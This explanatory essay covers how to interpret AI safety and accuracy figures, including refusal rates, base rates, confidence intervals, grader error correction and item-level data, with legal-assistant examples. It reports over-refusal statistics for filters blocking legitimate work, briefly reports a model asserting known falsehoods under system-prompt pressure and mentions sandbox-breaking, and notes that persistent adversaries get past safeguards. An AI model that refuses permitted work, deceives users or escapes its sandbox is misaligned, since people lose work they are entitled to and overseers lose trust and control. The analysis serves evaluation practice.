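Anthropic adjusted all of these in its 2026 releases. When it launched Claude Fable 5 in June, it said it had tuned the safeguards conservatively and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. It had also hidden some safeguards from users, which let it aim them more narrowly, and it later apologised for hiding them. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company's explanation that visible safeguards are easier to work around, so keeping them robust would mean more false positives for a while.

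The next version, Fable 5.1, was better at hacking, so Anthropic kept what it called "a wider safety margin". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model still reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. It also mentions a narrower prohibition, since Fable 5.1 lets every user search source code for security flaws. A customer who noticed fewer blocks in September could not have told how much of the change came from a better filter and how much from allowing more tasks.

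### One million requests

A third of the requests in the hypothetical test are prohibited. In real use the share is far lower. Suppose it is 1 in 1,000. A million customer requests would then include 1,000 prohibited requests and 999,000 legitimate ones.

At 97% coverage, the filter stops 970 of the 1,000 prohibited requests and lets 30 through. At 2% over-refusal, it also blocks 19,980 of the 999,000 legitimate requests. Only 970 of the 20,950 refusals, or 4.6%, are correct.

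In general, with a base rate *b*, refusal coverage *c* and over-refusal rate *o*, the share of refusals that are correct is

*bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*o*)

In the test, *b* is one third, and 96% of the refusals are correct (970 out of 1,010). The filter is the same in real use, but legitimate requests are so much more common there that 2% of them far outnumber 97% of the prohibited ones. The over-refusal rate would have to fall below 0.1% for even half of the refusals to be correct at the real-use base rate.

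Two of the inputs are uncertain. Testers often choose legitimate requests that look suspicious, because ordinary questions about leases would never trigger the filter. If the provider did so here, 2% overstates how often the filter blocks legitimate requests in ordinary use, and the filter may wrongly block far fewer than 19,980 requests. The base rate is usually an estimate, since nobody has a complete count of the prohibited requests that got through.

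A law firm mainly needs the over-refusal rate, preferably measured on questions like its own. At a rate of 2%, a lawyer who sends ten legitimate requests on each of 250 working days would have about 50 blocked a year, or roughly one a week. That is tolerable if the lawyer can rephrase the question in a minute, but less so just before a hearing.

If the firm keeps a log of refusals, it should also know the 4.6% figure, because a partner who assumed from a refusal that a junior lawyer intended something improper would be wrong about 95% of the time.

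A regulator responsible for preventing harm needs to know how many prohibited requests got through, 30 in this case, broken down by what users asked for. The regulator can't calculate that number from coverage alone, because the number also depends on the base rate of prohibited requests and the volume of use. With 100 million requests and the same rates, 3,000 prohibited requests would get through. The regulator also has some reason to look at the 19,980 legitimate requests the filter blocked, particularly if the people who made them are mostly public defenders or doctors.

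The same arithmetic helps in choosing a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 would block about 18,000 fewer legitimate requests per million and answer 90 more prohibited ones, which is 200 fewer wrongful blocks for each additional prohibited request answered. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.2 would stop 25 more prohibited requests but block about 130,000 more legitimate ones, or about 5,200 for each additional prohibited request stopped. Of the three settings, 0.5 is therefore the best choice only if answering one prohibited request does as much harm as blocking between 200 and 5,200 legitimate ones.

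Helping with a biological weapon surely does more harm than helping with an insulting poem. It is therefore hard to justify a single threshold for every hazard, or a single coverage figure that averages over them.

Averages can also hide which users over-refusal affects most. Suppose the firm's criminal defence team sends 10% of the requests but receives 80% of the wrongful blocks. The average over-refusal rate is still 2%, but the team's rate is 16%, compared with about 0.4% for everyone else.

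Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered, on average, in less than 5% of sessions. That figure includes correct blocks, and a session can contain many requests, so it is not an over-refusal rate. When a safeguard triggers, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that Artificial Analysis saw this on roughly 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly on science questions. Vals AI, another testing company, recorded refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. The average over all sessions was therefore almost no use to a biologist trying to predict how often the safeguards would trigger.

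### What "coverage" leaves open

The most basic fact about a test set is which hazards it lists. AILuminate, a public benchmark that condenses its results into a grade, has its own list, as does each large developer. Deployers can also write their own. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on gpt-oss-safeguard describes two filter models that classify text according to a policy the user supplies, so two law firms could run the same filter and prohibit different things.

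Adding one category of request to the list can change a model's score a good deal. *Section 8*, an online summary of part of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model responded harmlessly to 97.84% of prohibited requests overall, compared with 99.27% for the older Claude Opus 4.6. Almost all of the gap came from requests about illegal and controlled substances, where Mythos Preview failed more than 25% of the time and Opus 4.6 less than 5%.

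Anthropic had only just added that category. Without it, the two models would have looked about equally safe, and a failure rate of one in four would have gone unreported. Even with the category included, the overall score was close to 98%, because the category made up only a small part of the test (at most about 9%, if every request counted equally). A firm that defends people accused of drug offences would learn far more from the category score than from the overall score.

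Language matters in the same way. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian and found minimal differences, but a law firm in Warsaw would still have no figure for Polish. Scores can also change by different amounts in different languages when a model is updated. Between two versions of Google's Gemini Flash model, the score for unsafe text fell by 1.35 percentage points on the main test and by 5.45 points on the multilingual one, according to Google DeepMind's model card for the newer version, *Gemini 3.6 Flash*.

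Most test sets also consist largely of single messages, but a lawyer may work on one case in the same conversation for days. Anthropic tests both single messages and longer conversations, and the results differed for Mythos 5.1, the version of its September model with looser safeguards. It gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but did about as well as its predecessor in longer conversations.

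The type of user probably makes the largest difference. A skilled adversary learns from each refusal and tries again, while the requests in a fixed test stay the same however the system responds. Skilled adversaries therefore get past safeguards more often than a fixed test would suggest.

Persistence alone can improve a user's chance of getting past a filter. If each attempt had an independent 3% chance of getting past the hypothetical filter, there would be a 26% chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeded. Real attempts aren't independent, so the actual chance over ten attempts could be higher or lower than 26%, but it is unlikely to be 3%.

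Developers therefore run separate tests with requests designed to defeat the safeguards. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its set of such tests about cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but the set of attacks is fixed, and new attacks will appear after release. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists coverage and adversarial robustness under separate headings in its contents, and Anthropic's September card also separates them. In June, Anthropic described breaking Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)", which is vaguer than a percentage but harder to misread.

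Finally, the same model can have very different coverage rates depending on whether the tester examined the bare model or the whole product. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos share the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos.

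The September card reports that Mythos 5.1 rarely over-refused in Anthropic's standard tests of harmful and harmless requests. But most customers use Fable 5.1, which has additional filters, and the card acknowledges that these still block some benign requests. A buyer who assumed the low over-refusal rate applied to Fable would be disappointed, especially if they worked in security.

paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, found a price for those filters in Anthropic's own results. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of work done through typed computer commands, because the cybersecurity safeguards interfered with tasks that had nothing to do with cybersecurity. The blog post also reports that, in Anthropic's attack tests, every successful attack ran on the fallback model that takes over after a block. If so, testing the main model and its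 filter would have missed every one of those failures.

The surrounding product can also make a model safer. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, its chat service. The system prompt there (instructions that the model receives before the user's first message) contains safety instructions. A vendor that builds a legal assistant on the same model writes its own system prompt, so it can't assume the same improvement.

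### Refusal figures in the system cards of late 2026

The three largest American developers all test for harmful responses and unnecessary refusals, but they publish different quantities.

Anthropic's most recent figures are for Fable 5.2, released on November 9. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1 in early testing across three of its products. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If those were the only two kinds, roughly three quarters of the Fable 5.1 blocks concerned cybersecurity. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

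If that is right, most of the blocks that disappeared were probably mistakes, and the new filter is an improvement. But "55% fewer", like the hypothetical provider's 70% fewer hallucinations, is a relative figure, and a customer can't work out from it how many remain. The 55% figure also combines correct and wrongful blocks, so nobody can calculate an over-refusal rate from it.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi sees "noticeable slippage" in some of the card's harmlessness results for the model's trained refusals, though most of the rates remain very high. thezvi also suggests that the model is often right and the scoring rubric wrong, which would mean that a falling score is partly due to the grading.

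One of the main metrics on OpenAI's evaluations page, "not_unsafe", uses an automatic grader to check that a response contains nothing unsafe. A model can pass by refusing or by answering only the harmless part of a request, so the metric differs slightly from a refusal rate. A model that refused everything would score 100%, so OpenAI's standard test set also covers over-refusals. OpenAI also created a harder "challenge" set to measure further progress.

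OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones, which it calls a Pareto improvement. This is the right kind of claim, because moving the refusal threshold alone could not improve both measures. But the test used challenging requests from real use and from people paid to provoke failures, so a law firm could not use even the exact percentages to work out how often the model refuses ordinary work.

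Google reports safety scores as changes from one model to the next. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* reports that the model scored 1.17 percentage points higher than Gemini 3.6 Flash on the main text safety test, where lower is better, and that unjustified refusals were low. A rise of 1.17 points could take a model from 1% to 2.17%, more than doubling its failures, or from 20% to 21.17%, a small relative increase. If Google used the same test for both releases, the rise cancelled most of Gemini 3.6 Flash's 1.35-point improvement, which a reader of only one card would not see. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* has the same format and notes that the scores come from automated evaluations, not human graders or red teams (people who try to make the system fail).

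The October documents for Gemini 4 Argon are much longer, with a 14-page model card and a 217-page safety report, but the refusal results are no easier to use. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi sums up the model card's scores for safety, tone and refusals as "number is better", and complains that Google compares Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and with Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, so that Argon always wins.

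Readers cannot use these figures to rank the three companies, because the requests, policies and graders all differ. Mythos Preview's 97.84% covers a broad set of prohibited requests, most of them presumably straightforward, while GPT-6 Astra's 91.5% covers only attempts to defeat the safeguards against cyberattacks. The higher figure therefore doesn't show that Anthropic's model is safer. Comparisons between two models from the same company are sounder if the company kept the test the same.

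Readers can also mistake small differences between scores near 100% for trivial ones. The harmless-response rates of Opus 4.6 (99.27%) and Mythos Preview (97.84%) are less than two points apart, but Mythos Preview, the newer model, failed about three times as often (2.16% versus 0.73%). Its over-refusal rate was much lower, at 0.06% compared with 0.71% for Opus 4.6. The newer model therefore looks worse if only the harmless-response rate is reported, and much better if only the over-refusal rate is. It might well be better for a law firm with few harmful requests and many sensitive ones, provided that the firm's lawyers don't rely on how it handles questions about drugs.

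The test does not measure what share of the people who want to misuse the system are stopped, or what share of its refusals are justified, though a lay reader could also take 99% to mean either. Even a perfect score would mean only that the testers found no failures among the requests they tried. A September update to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) makes this point about the company's alignment tests, which check whether the model behaves as intended: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

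## How much certainty a finite test can give

The hypothetical research assistant gave bad answers to 60 of 500 questions, or 12%. The same assistant might have given 52 bad answers, or 69, to a different 500 questions from the same source. The 12% is therefore an estimate of the true rate, which is the share of bad answers the assistant would give across all possible questions of that kind.

### The interval around 12%

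A confidence interval shows how far the luck of the draw could plausibly have moved the result. Let *p* be the observed failure rate and *n* the number of questions. The simplest calculation starts from the standard error, which measures how much *p* typically varies from one sample to the next:

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For the hypothetical assistant this is 1.45 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% interval of about 9.2% to 14.8%. The Wilson interval is slightly more complicated and works better when failures are rare or the test is small:

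(*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *z* = 1.96, it runs from 9.4% to 15.1%.

The 95% means that if the provider drew many sets of 500 questions and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. Nobody can tell whether this interval is one of those that miss it. Strictly speaking, the interval does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of lying between 9.4% and 15.1%, because that chance also depends on which rates seemed plausible before the test. With 500 questions and no strong expectation beforehand, the two readings give almost the same numbers, so confusing them makes little practical difference.

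Treating the interval as a forecast for one firm is a more serious mistake. Even if the true rate is exactly 12%, a firm that asks 50 questions could easily get from 2 to 11 bad answers, or 4% to 22%. A partner who tries the assistant for a week and sees two errors has learned very little about whether the provider's figure is right.

Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many questions. With 2,000 questions and the same 12%, the hypothetical provider would get an interval of 10.6% to 13.5%.

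The simple formula relies on the central limit theorem, the result that averages of large samples follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the formula usually produces error bars that are too small when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions. Suppose that only 20 of the 500 questions concern bankruptcy and that the hypothetical assistant gets one of them wrong. The simple formula gives an interval of −4.6% to 14.6%, which includes impossible negative rates. Wilson's formula gives 0.9% to 23.6%. A provider that publishes a separate rate for each area of law can easily have many questions in total but very little evidence in any one area.

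Many published test results have no uncertainty interval. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

In January 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American measurement agency, published a draft guide to running automated benchmarks, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (AI 800-2). The draft includes guidance on quantifying uncertainty and qualifying claims, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). NIST describes the practices as voluntary and preliminary. They are mainly for technical staff, though NIST also invited comments from business decision-makers and procurement specialists who use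 evaluation reports.

### When the test finds no failures

Suppose a later version of the hypothetical assistant answers 500 questions without inventing a case. The provider still couldn't justify writing that it never invents cases, because an assistant that occasionally does could also answer 500 questions without inventing one.

If the true failure rate is *p* and the answers are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* answers is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

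(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is very nearly −3. For small rates ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

This is the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) explained it to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to remember it whenever someone reports a complication rate of zero. They give the rule for samples of more than 30.

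Zero failures in 500 answers is consistent with a true failure rate of up to 0.6%. At that rate, a large firm that asks 10,000 questions a year could receive 60 invented cases.

To support a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 1,000, the provider needs about 3,000 test cases with no failures. For fewer than 1 in 100,000, the kind of rate Pieces Technologies advertised to hospitals, it needs about 300,000. Grading that many answers at five minutes each would take one person more than 12 years of full-time work. If one case fails, the total needed to support the same claim rises to about 470,000.

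The bound is a worst case, so a buyer who treats it as the expected rate will be too pessimistic. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistics paper, argues that people should combine the test result with their other knowledge, and warns that deliberately cautious bounds can backfire when people use them in later decisions. This objection is strong when a firm already has years of records from a similar tool, but weaker when the background knowledge belongs to the seller. A provider that is confident in its product will start by assuming a low rate, whereas the rule of three at least gives buyer and seller the same answer.

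### Errors by the grader

Since nobody will read 300,000 answers by hand, a provider with such a test will use a second model as the grader. Its mistakes distort rare failure rates most. It makes false alarms, flagging sound responses as failures, and misses, passing responses that really failed. The share of responses that it flags is

observed rate = true rate × (1 − misses) + (1 − true rate) × false alarms

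Here "misses" is a share of the real failures and "false alarms" a share of the sound responses. Rearranging gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate − false alarms) / (1 − false alarms − misses)

Suppose the grader flags 3% of the hypothetical assistant's answers, and that it wrongly flags 2% of sound answers and misses 20% of bad ones. The true rate of bad answers is then (0.03 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02), or about 1.3%. In every 1,000 answers, the grader flags about 10 of the 13 bad ones and about 20 sound ones, so about two thirds of its flags are wrong.

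The same grader would report a true rate of 12% as 11.4%, which is a small error. It overstates true rates below about 9% and understates higher ones. When the true rate is low, sound responses outnumber bad ones by so much that the grader flags more sound responses by mistake than it misses bad ones.

This is the base-rate effect that made most of the hypothetical filter's refusals wrong, and it also occurs in medical screening. *The First Positive*, a paper on medical tests, calculates that for a condition affecting 1 person in 250,000, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 13,000 reduces the share of positive results that are correct from 100% to 4.9%. In a test of 300,000 answers with a true failure rate of 1 in 100,000, a grader with a 0.1% false-alarm rate would flag about 300 sound answers and at most 3 bad ones. A provider could have lawyers reread the flagged answers in a few days. That would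 remove the false alarms, but any bad answers the grader missed would remain among the roughly 299,700 it didn't flag.

Rogan and Gladen published the correction for medical tests in 1978. Several recent papers apply it to AI graders, including *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), which writes it for failure rates as above. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adds an interval that allows for uncertainty about both the grader and the test. The provider has people check some of the grader's verdicts, estimates the rates of false alarms and misses from that sample, and includes the uncertainty of those estimates in the final result.

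The number of answers that people check can affect the uncertainty more than the number the automated grader checks. Suppose the hypothetical provider's grader flags 300 of 10,000 answers. The provider estimates the grader's 2% false-alarm rate from 200 answers that people judged sound, and its 20% miss rate from 50 that they judged bad. Lee and colleagues' formula then gives an interval from zero to about 3.5% for the true share of bad answers. If people check 2,000 sound answers and the false-alarm rate is still 2%, the interval shrinks to roughly 0.4% to 2.2%. Having the grader check more answers would barely have narrowed it. Lee and colleagues point out that the sound and bad samples seldom contribute equally to the uncertainty, so a provider with a limited budget should concentrate on the one that contributes more.

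A weak grader's results may be impossible to correct. If the grader flags 40% of sound answers and misses 50% of bad ones, the denominator is 0.1, so a change of one percentage point in the observed rate moves the corrected rate by ten points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that intervals can widen sharply in such cases. The formula can also give a negative rate, as it would if the observed rate were 1.5% and the false-alarm rate were 2%, as above. A negative result usually means that failures are too rare for that grader to measure.

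A grader that reports no failures at all creates a different problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines an AI grader for agents that carry out transactions in conversation with customers. It recognised only about a fifth of the patterns of failure, and on one batch it reported a failure rate of zero. The paper's conclusion is that such a zero puts no limit on the true rate unless someone has independent human data. With that data, the rule of three needs a small change:

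*p* ≈ 3 / (*n* × (1 − misses))

When a grader flags none of 500 answers, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.75% if the grader misses 20% of failures and 3% if it misses 80%. If nobody has measured the grader's miss rate, there is no upper bound to report.

The correction still works if failures become more or less common, but it assumes that the grader recognises them equally well in the new setting. A provider that checks its grader on contract questions and then uses it on tax questions may get the wrong failure rate. The correction also treats the human verdicts as correct, although human graders disagreed about some answers in the Stanford test of legal tools.

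Even an imperfect check on automated scores is much better than none. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to compare the scores with human judgements on a representative sample.

### Related questions and repeated runs

All these formulas assume that the test cases are independent. Suppose the hypothetical provider wrote its 500 questions by choosing 100 court decisions and asking five questions about each. If the assistant's search cannot find one of the decisions, all five answers will probably be bad. The 500 results therefore give much less information than results from 500 independent questions would.

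When every group has *m* questions and the results within a group have correlation *r*, the effective sample is roughly

effective sample = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

With five questions per decision and a correlation of 0.5, the 500 questions provide about as much information as 167 independent ones, and the interval around 12% widens to between 7.9% and 17.8%. If the results within each group were always identical, the test would provide only as much information as 100 independent questions. A test with no failures would then be consistent with a true failure rate of up to 3%, instead of 0.6%.

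*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) measured how much allowing for grouped questions changes the standard error on real tests. Miller, who works at Anthropic, treats a test's questions as a sample from a much larger imaginary pool and calculates standard errors that allow for grouping. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 from the usual calculation. The adjustment nearly doubled the standard error on MGSM, which asks the same mathematics questions in several languages, but raised it by only about 10% on RACE-H, another reading test. The models are from 2024, and newer ones would give different figures, but any test with grouped questions needs the same adjustment.

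*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) builds on this to cover how to plan a test's precision from earlier results. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) also builds on it, combining the allowance for grouping with the grader correction. The researchers used GPT-5.4 to decide whether points from different reviewers of the same scientific paper were similar, and checked its decisions against 164 pairs with known answers. They built their intervals by resampling whole papers 10,000 times, because points about the same paper are related.

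Asking the same question again adds less information than asking a new one. A language model can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time, so a test result depends on both the choice of questions and chance variation in the answers. Repetition reduces only the effect of that variation. In an example from Miller where the questions range evenly from very easy to very hard, asking each one twice cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and asking each four times cuts it by half. No number of repetitions can cut it by more than two thirds. If the hypothetical provider ran its 500 questions ten times and entered all 5,000 answers in the Wilson formula, its interval would be much too narrow.

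Providers sometimes lower a model's temperature, a setting that controls how much its answers vary, to get steadier results. Miller advises against doing this just to reduce noise, because it changes the model's behaviour and can bias the score. A customer who uses the ordinary setting would also get a different product from the one tested.

Whether repetition is enough depends on what the provider wants to claim. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (February 2026) distinguishes accuracy on a test's own questions from accuracy on the wider range of similar questions. In data from 22 models, some pairs differed clearly on the test's own questions, but not after NIST allowed for the test being only a sample of similar questions. A law firm almost always wants to know accuracy on the wider range, because its lawyers will not be asking the provider's 500 questions.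 NIST also demonstrates a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty. This model gives narrower intervals but requires more assumptions, which a provider using it would have to disclose.

Repeated runs also show whether a system fails on the same questions each time, which an average failure rate conceals. The Princeton researchers ran 14 models five times on each task and found that the same model often produced different outcomes under identical conditions. Suppose two assistants both have a failure rate of 12%. One always fails on questions about repealed statutes, and the other fails unpredictably on any question. A firm can keep its lawyers from using the first for repealed statutes, but it has to check every answer from the second. According to Princeton University, the accuracy of models released between early 2024 and late 2025 rose steadily, while their overall reliability,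 which includes this kind of consistency, improved only slightly.

### When a new version is really better

Suppose a provider tests the hypothetical assistant before and after an update, using a separate set of 500 questions each time, and bad answers fall from 60 (12%) to 45 (9%). The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, about 1.9 percentage points. The interval for the improvement runs from −0.8 to 6.8 points, so the update may not have improved the assistant.

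If both versions answered the same 500 questions, the provider can do better by comparing them question by question. The result then depends on how many answers changed:

| | Few answers changed | Many answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Bad answer from both versions | 40 | 10 |
| Bad answer from the old version only | 20 | 50 |
| Bad answer from the new version only | 5 | 35 |
| Bad answer from neither | 435 | 405 |
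| Improvement | 3 points | 3 points |
| 95% interval | 1.1 to 4.9 points | −0.6 to 6.6 points |

The published rates are 12% and 9% in both columns, but only the first column is good evidence of an improvement. A net gain of 15 answers is unlikely to be luck when it comes from 20 improvements and 5 new errors, but it could well be luck when it comes from 50 improvements and 35 new errors. The provider should also look at the new errors individually, because even in the first column the update broke five answers that a firm may have been relying on.

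Miller recommends this paired comparison whenever two models answer the same questions, and calculates how many questions a test needs. Under assumptions Miller considers reasonable, a test needs about 1,000 independent questions to detect a true difference of 3 points four times out of five. A test with 198 questions, each asked once, reliably detects only differences of about 13 points or more. If each model answers every question ten times, that threshold falls to 7.5 points.

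The Stanford test had about as many questions, 202. Its largest gap was between the hallucination rates of Lexis+ AI (17%) and Westlaw's tool (33%). Even without pairing, the interval for that gap is roughly 8 to 24 points, so chance is a poor explanation for it. The gap between Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI is too small to justify choosing one over the other.

Picking the best of many results biases the reported failure rate downward. Suppose the hypothetical provider tests 20 versions that all have a true failure rate of 12%, each on a fresh set of 500 questions. The best will probably show a failure rate of about 9% through luck alone. If the provider releases that version and publishes that figure, customers will see more errors than they expected. The provider can correct this by testing the chosen version again on new questions and publishing the second result.

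FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported in October 2026 on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions on which Scale AI had evaluated about 30 models. The best models answered about 67% of the questions correctly. With 600 questions, that score has a margin of error of nearly 4 percentage points either way, so part of the top model's lead on such a leaderboard is probably due to chance.

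### Releasing results question by question

A customer who has only the totals cannot make the paired comparison, allow for grouped questions or regrade a sample. These tasks require item-level data: each question with its response and grade, and preferably the run number and the source of the question. According to the Princeton comment, NIST's draft suggests that evaluators consider publishing item-level results as well as totals.

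*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that releasing results for each test question should be the default. It presents OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 test questions. The models with the highest scores elsewhere tended to get some of these questions wrong, which can be a sign of a faulty answer key.

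One of their findings would not have shown up in a total score. A task in bAbI, an older reasoning test, is meant to measure deduction. It gives statements such as "Wolves are afraid of mice" and "Emily is a wolf" and asks what Emily is afraid of. When they grouped the 1,000 questions by which models got them right, the groups largely matched the animal in the correct answer. For example, all 240 questions with the answer "sheep" fell into one group. Scores therefore seemed to depend partly on which animal a model tended to name.

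The usual objection to publishing questions is that developers could train on them, which would make the next test worthless. The OpenEval researchers reply that publication also helps developers filter the questions out of their training data, and that evaluators can hold some back, restrict access or delay release. This reply is only partly convincing, since filtering depends on the developer's good faith. For a commercial legal tool, restricted access seems better. The hypothetical provider could show all 500 responses to a regulator or a large customer under a confidentiality agreement, and publish only the counts. It would need a similar restriction anyway if any questions came from real clients.

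Cost is a weaker objection, because the responses and grades already exist once the test is over. The provider mainly has to put them into a common format and check them.

### What no interval covers

Every calculation so far assumes that the test questions are a representative sample of the questions the assistant will get in use. If they are not, a larger test only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong rate. With 50,000 questions from settled areas of law, the hypothetical provider could narrow its interval to between 11.7% and 12.3%. But suppose a fifth of a firm's questions concern last month's court decisions, and the assistant gives bad answers to 40% of those and 12% of the rest. The firm would then get bad answers to 17.6% of its questions, which is outside both this interval and the original one.

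Fair samples are uncommon. Bean and colleagues found that more than a quarter of the benchmarks they reviewed drew at least some of their questions from whatever was readily available, and that fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Their example is an arithmetic test that reuses questions from an exam taken without a calculator. The examiners chose easy numbers, so a good score does not predict how a model will handle larger ones.

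NAAIMES calls this external validity, meaning whether test results hold in the real world, and treats it separately from the number of questions. No formula converts doubt about external validity into percentage points. The hypothetical provider can still state, next to "9.4% to 15.1%", that the questions came from settled law and were written by its own staff. A firm that handles mostly new legislation would then know that the interval does not apply to most of its work.

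## Known failure modes and what was not tested

The hypothetical research assistant's 12% is an average, and errors seldom spread evenly over the questions behind an average. Suppose this time that the 500 questions range over several areas of law, and that the provider sorts the results by subject:

| Questions about | Number | Bad answers | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled contract, employment and procedural law | 400 | 16 | 4% | 2.5% to 6.4% |
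| Statutes amended in the past year | 60 | 24 | 40% | 29% to 53% |
| Maritime law | 40 | 20 | 50% | 35% to 65% |
| All subjects | 500 | 60 | 12% | 9.4% to 15.1% |

Hardly any firm would see a rate of 12%. A firm can estimate its own rate from its own mix of questions:

firm's rate = sum over all groups of (group's share of the firm's questions × rate for the group)

A firm should expect bad answers to about 5% of its questions if 98% of them concern settled law and the rest are split evenly between the other two groups. A shipping firm that asks half its questions about maritime law and half about settled law should expect 27%. The provider could also lower the overall rate without improving the assistant. If it added 500 questions on settled law to the test and the assistant again got 4% of them wrong, the overall rate would fall from 12% to 8%.

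Errors can also cluster by language, conversation length and type of user. Anthropic found that topic and length interact in Claude Opus 5.5, which it released in September 2026. Compared with Opus 5, the model gave slightly fewer harmless responses to single messages, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. In longer conversations, it improved on biological weapons but got worse on influence operations and on tracking and surveillance. A single score for long conversations could have hidden both changes.

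The type of user matters partly because an error is more dangerous to someone who can't recognise it. A maritime lawyer will probably notice a wrong answer about liens, but a general practice lawyer with one shipping client is less likely to notice it and more likely to need the assistant.

Sorting results can also turn up failure modes that don't exist. If the true rate were 12% everywhere and the provider split its 500 questions into 25 topics of 20 questions each, there would be almost an even chance of at least one topic showing a rate of 30% or more. A provider that finds a topic with a high rate by looking through its results should therefore retest it with new questions before warning customers.

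### What a usable failure statement contains

The hypothetical provider might tell its customers: "The assistant may occasionally produce inaccurate results, particularly in complex or fast-changing areas of law. Users should exercise professional judgement." This is hardly better than a generic notice that AI can make mistakes, because "occasionally" could mean 0.1% or 40% of answers, and a lawyer can't easily tell whether a question is complex enough for the warning to apply.

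To repair the statement, the provider reads the 24 bad answers about amended statutes and finds the same cause in all of them. It can then write:

| Part | Repaired statement |
|---|---|
| Triggering condition | The question depends on a statute that the legislature amended within the past 12 months. |
| What goes wrong | The assistant quotes the old wording as current law. |
| How often | 24 of 60 such questions in our October 2026 test (40%, 95% interval 29% to 53%). |
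| Consequence | A lawyer may advise a client on a rule that no longer applies, or miss a shortened deadline. |
| How a user would notice | The answer looks normal and its link opens a real statute. The only sign is the date under the quotation, which is earlier than the amendment. |
| What to do | Compare the quotation with the current text on the legislature's website before relying on it. |

The trigger has to be something the user can recognise before relying on the answer. A lawyer can look up whether a legislature has recently amended a statute, but can't identify "questions that are difficult for the model" in advance. Explaining how to notice the error is also important here, because a firm that only checked whether the links worked would have missed all 24 errors.

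Following the advice also has to take less time than the assistant saves. In maritime law, half of the answers are bad. If users can't tell the good answers from the bad ones by reading them, the honest advice may be to use another source.

Deployers can control some triggers of failure, such as the system prompt. Anthropic's September 2026 system card describes Claude Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, because it more often goes along with system prompts that ask it to assert claims it knows to be false. A vendor building a legal assistant on that model could respond by removing an instruction such as "always tell the user that the search was complete" from its system prompt.

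### Measured, unmeasured and untested limits

A provider often can't give a number for the "how often" part. Suppose two firms trying out the hypothetical assistant noticed that, in long conversations, it kept applying Ohio law after a lawyer had moved on from an Ohio case to one in Texas. The provider has reproduced the error but has not counted how often it happens. It should describe the failure and write "not measured" in the "how often" part.

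None of the 500 questions covered tax law, so the provider has no rate or known failure to report and should write "not tested". Writing "performance may vary in tax law" would be misleading, because it suggests that someone had checked. Leaving tax law out is probably worse, since many readers will assume there is no problem.

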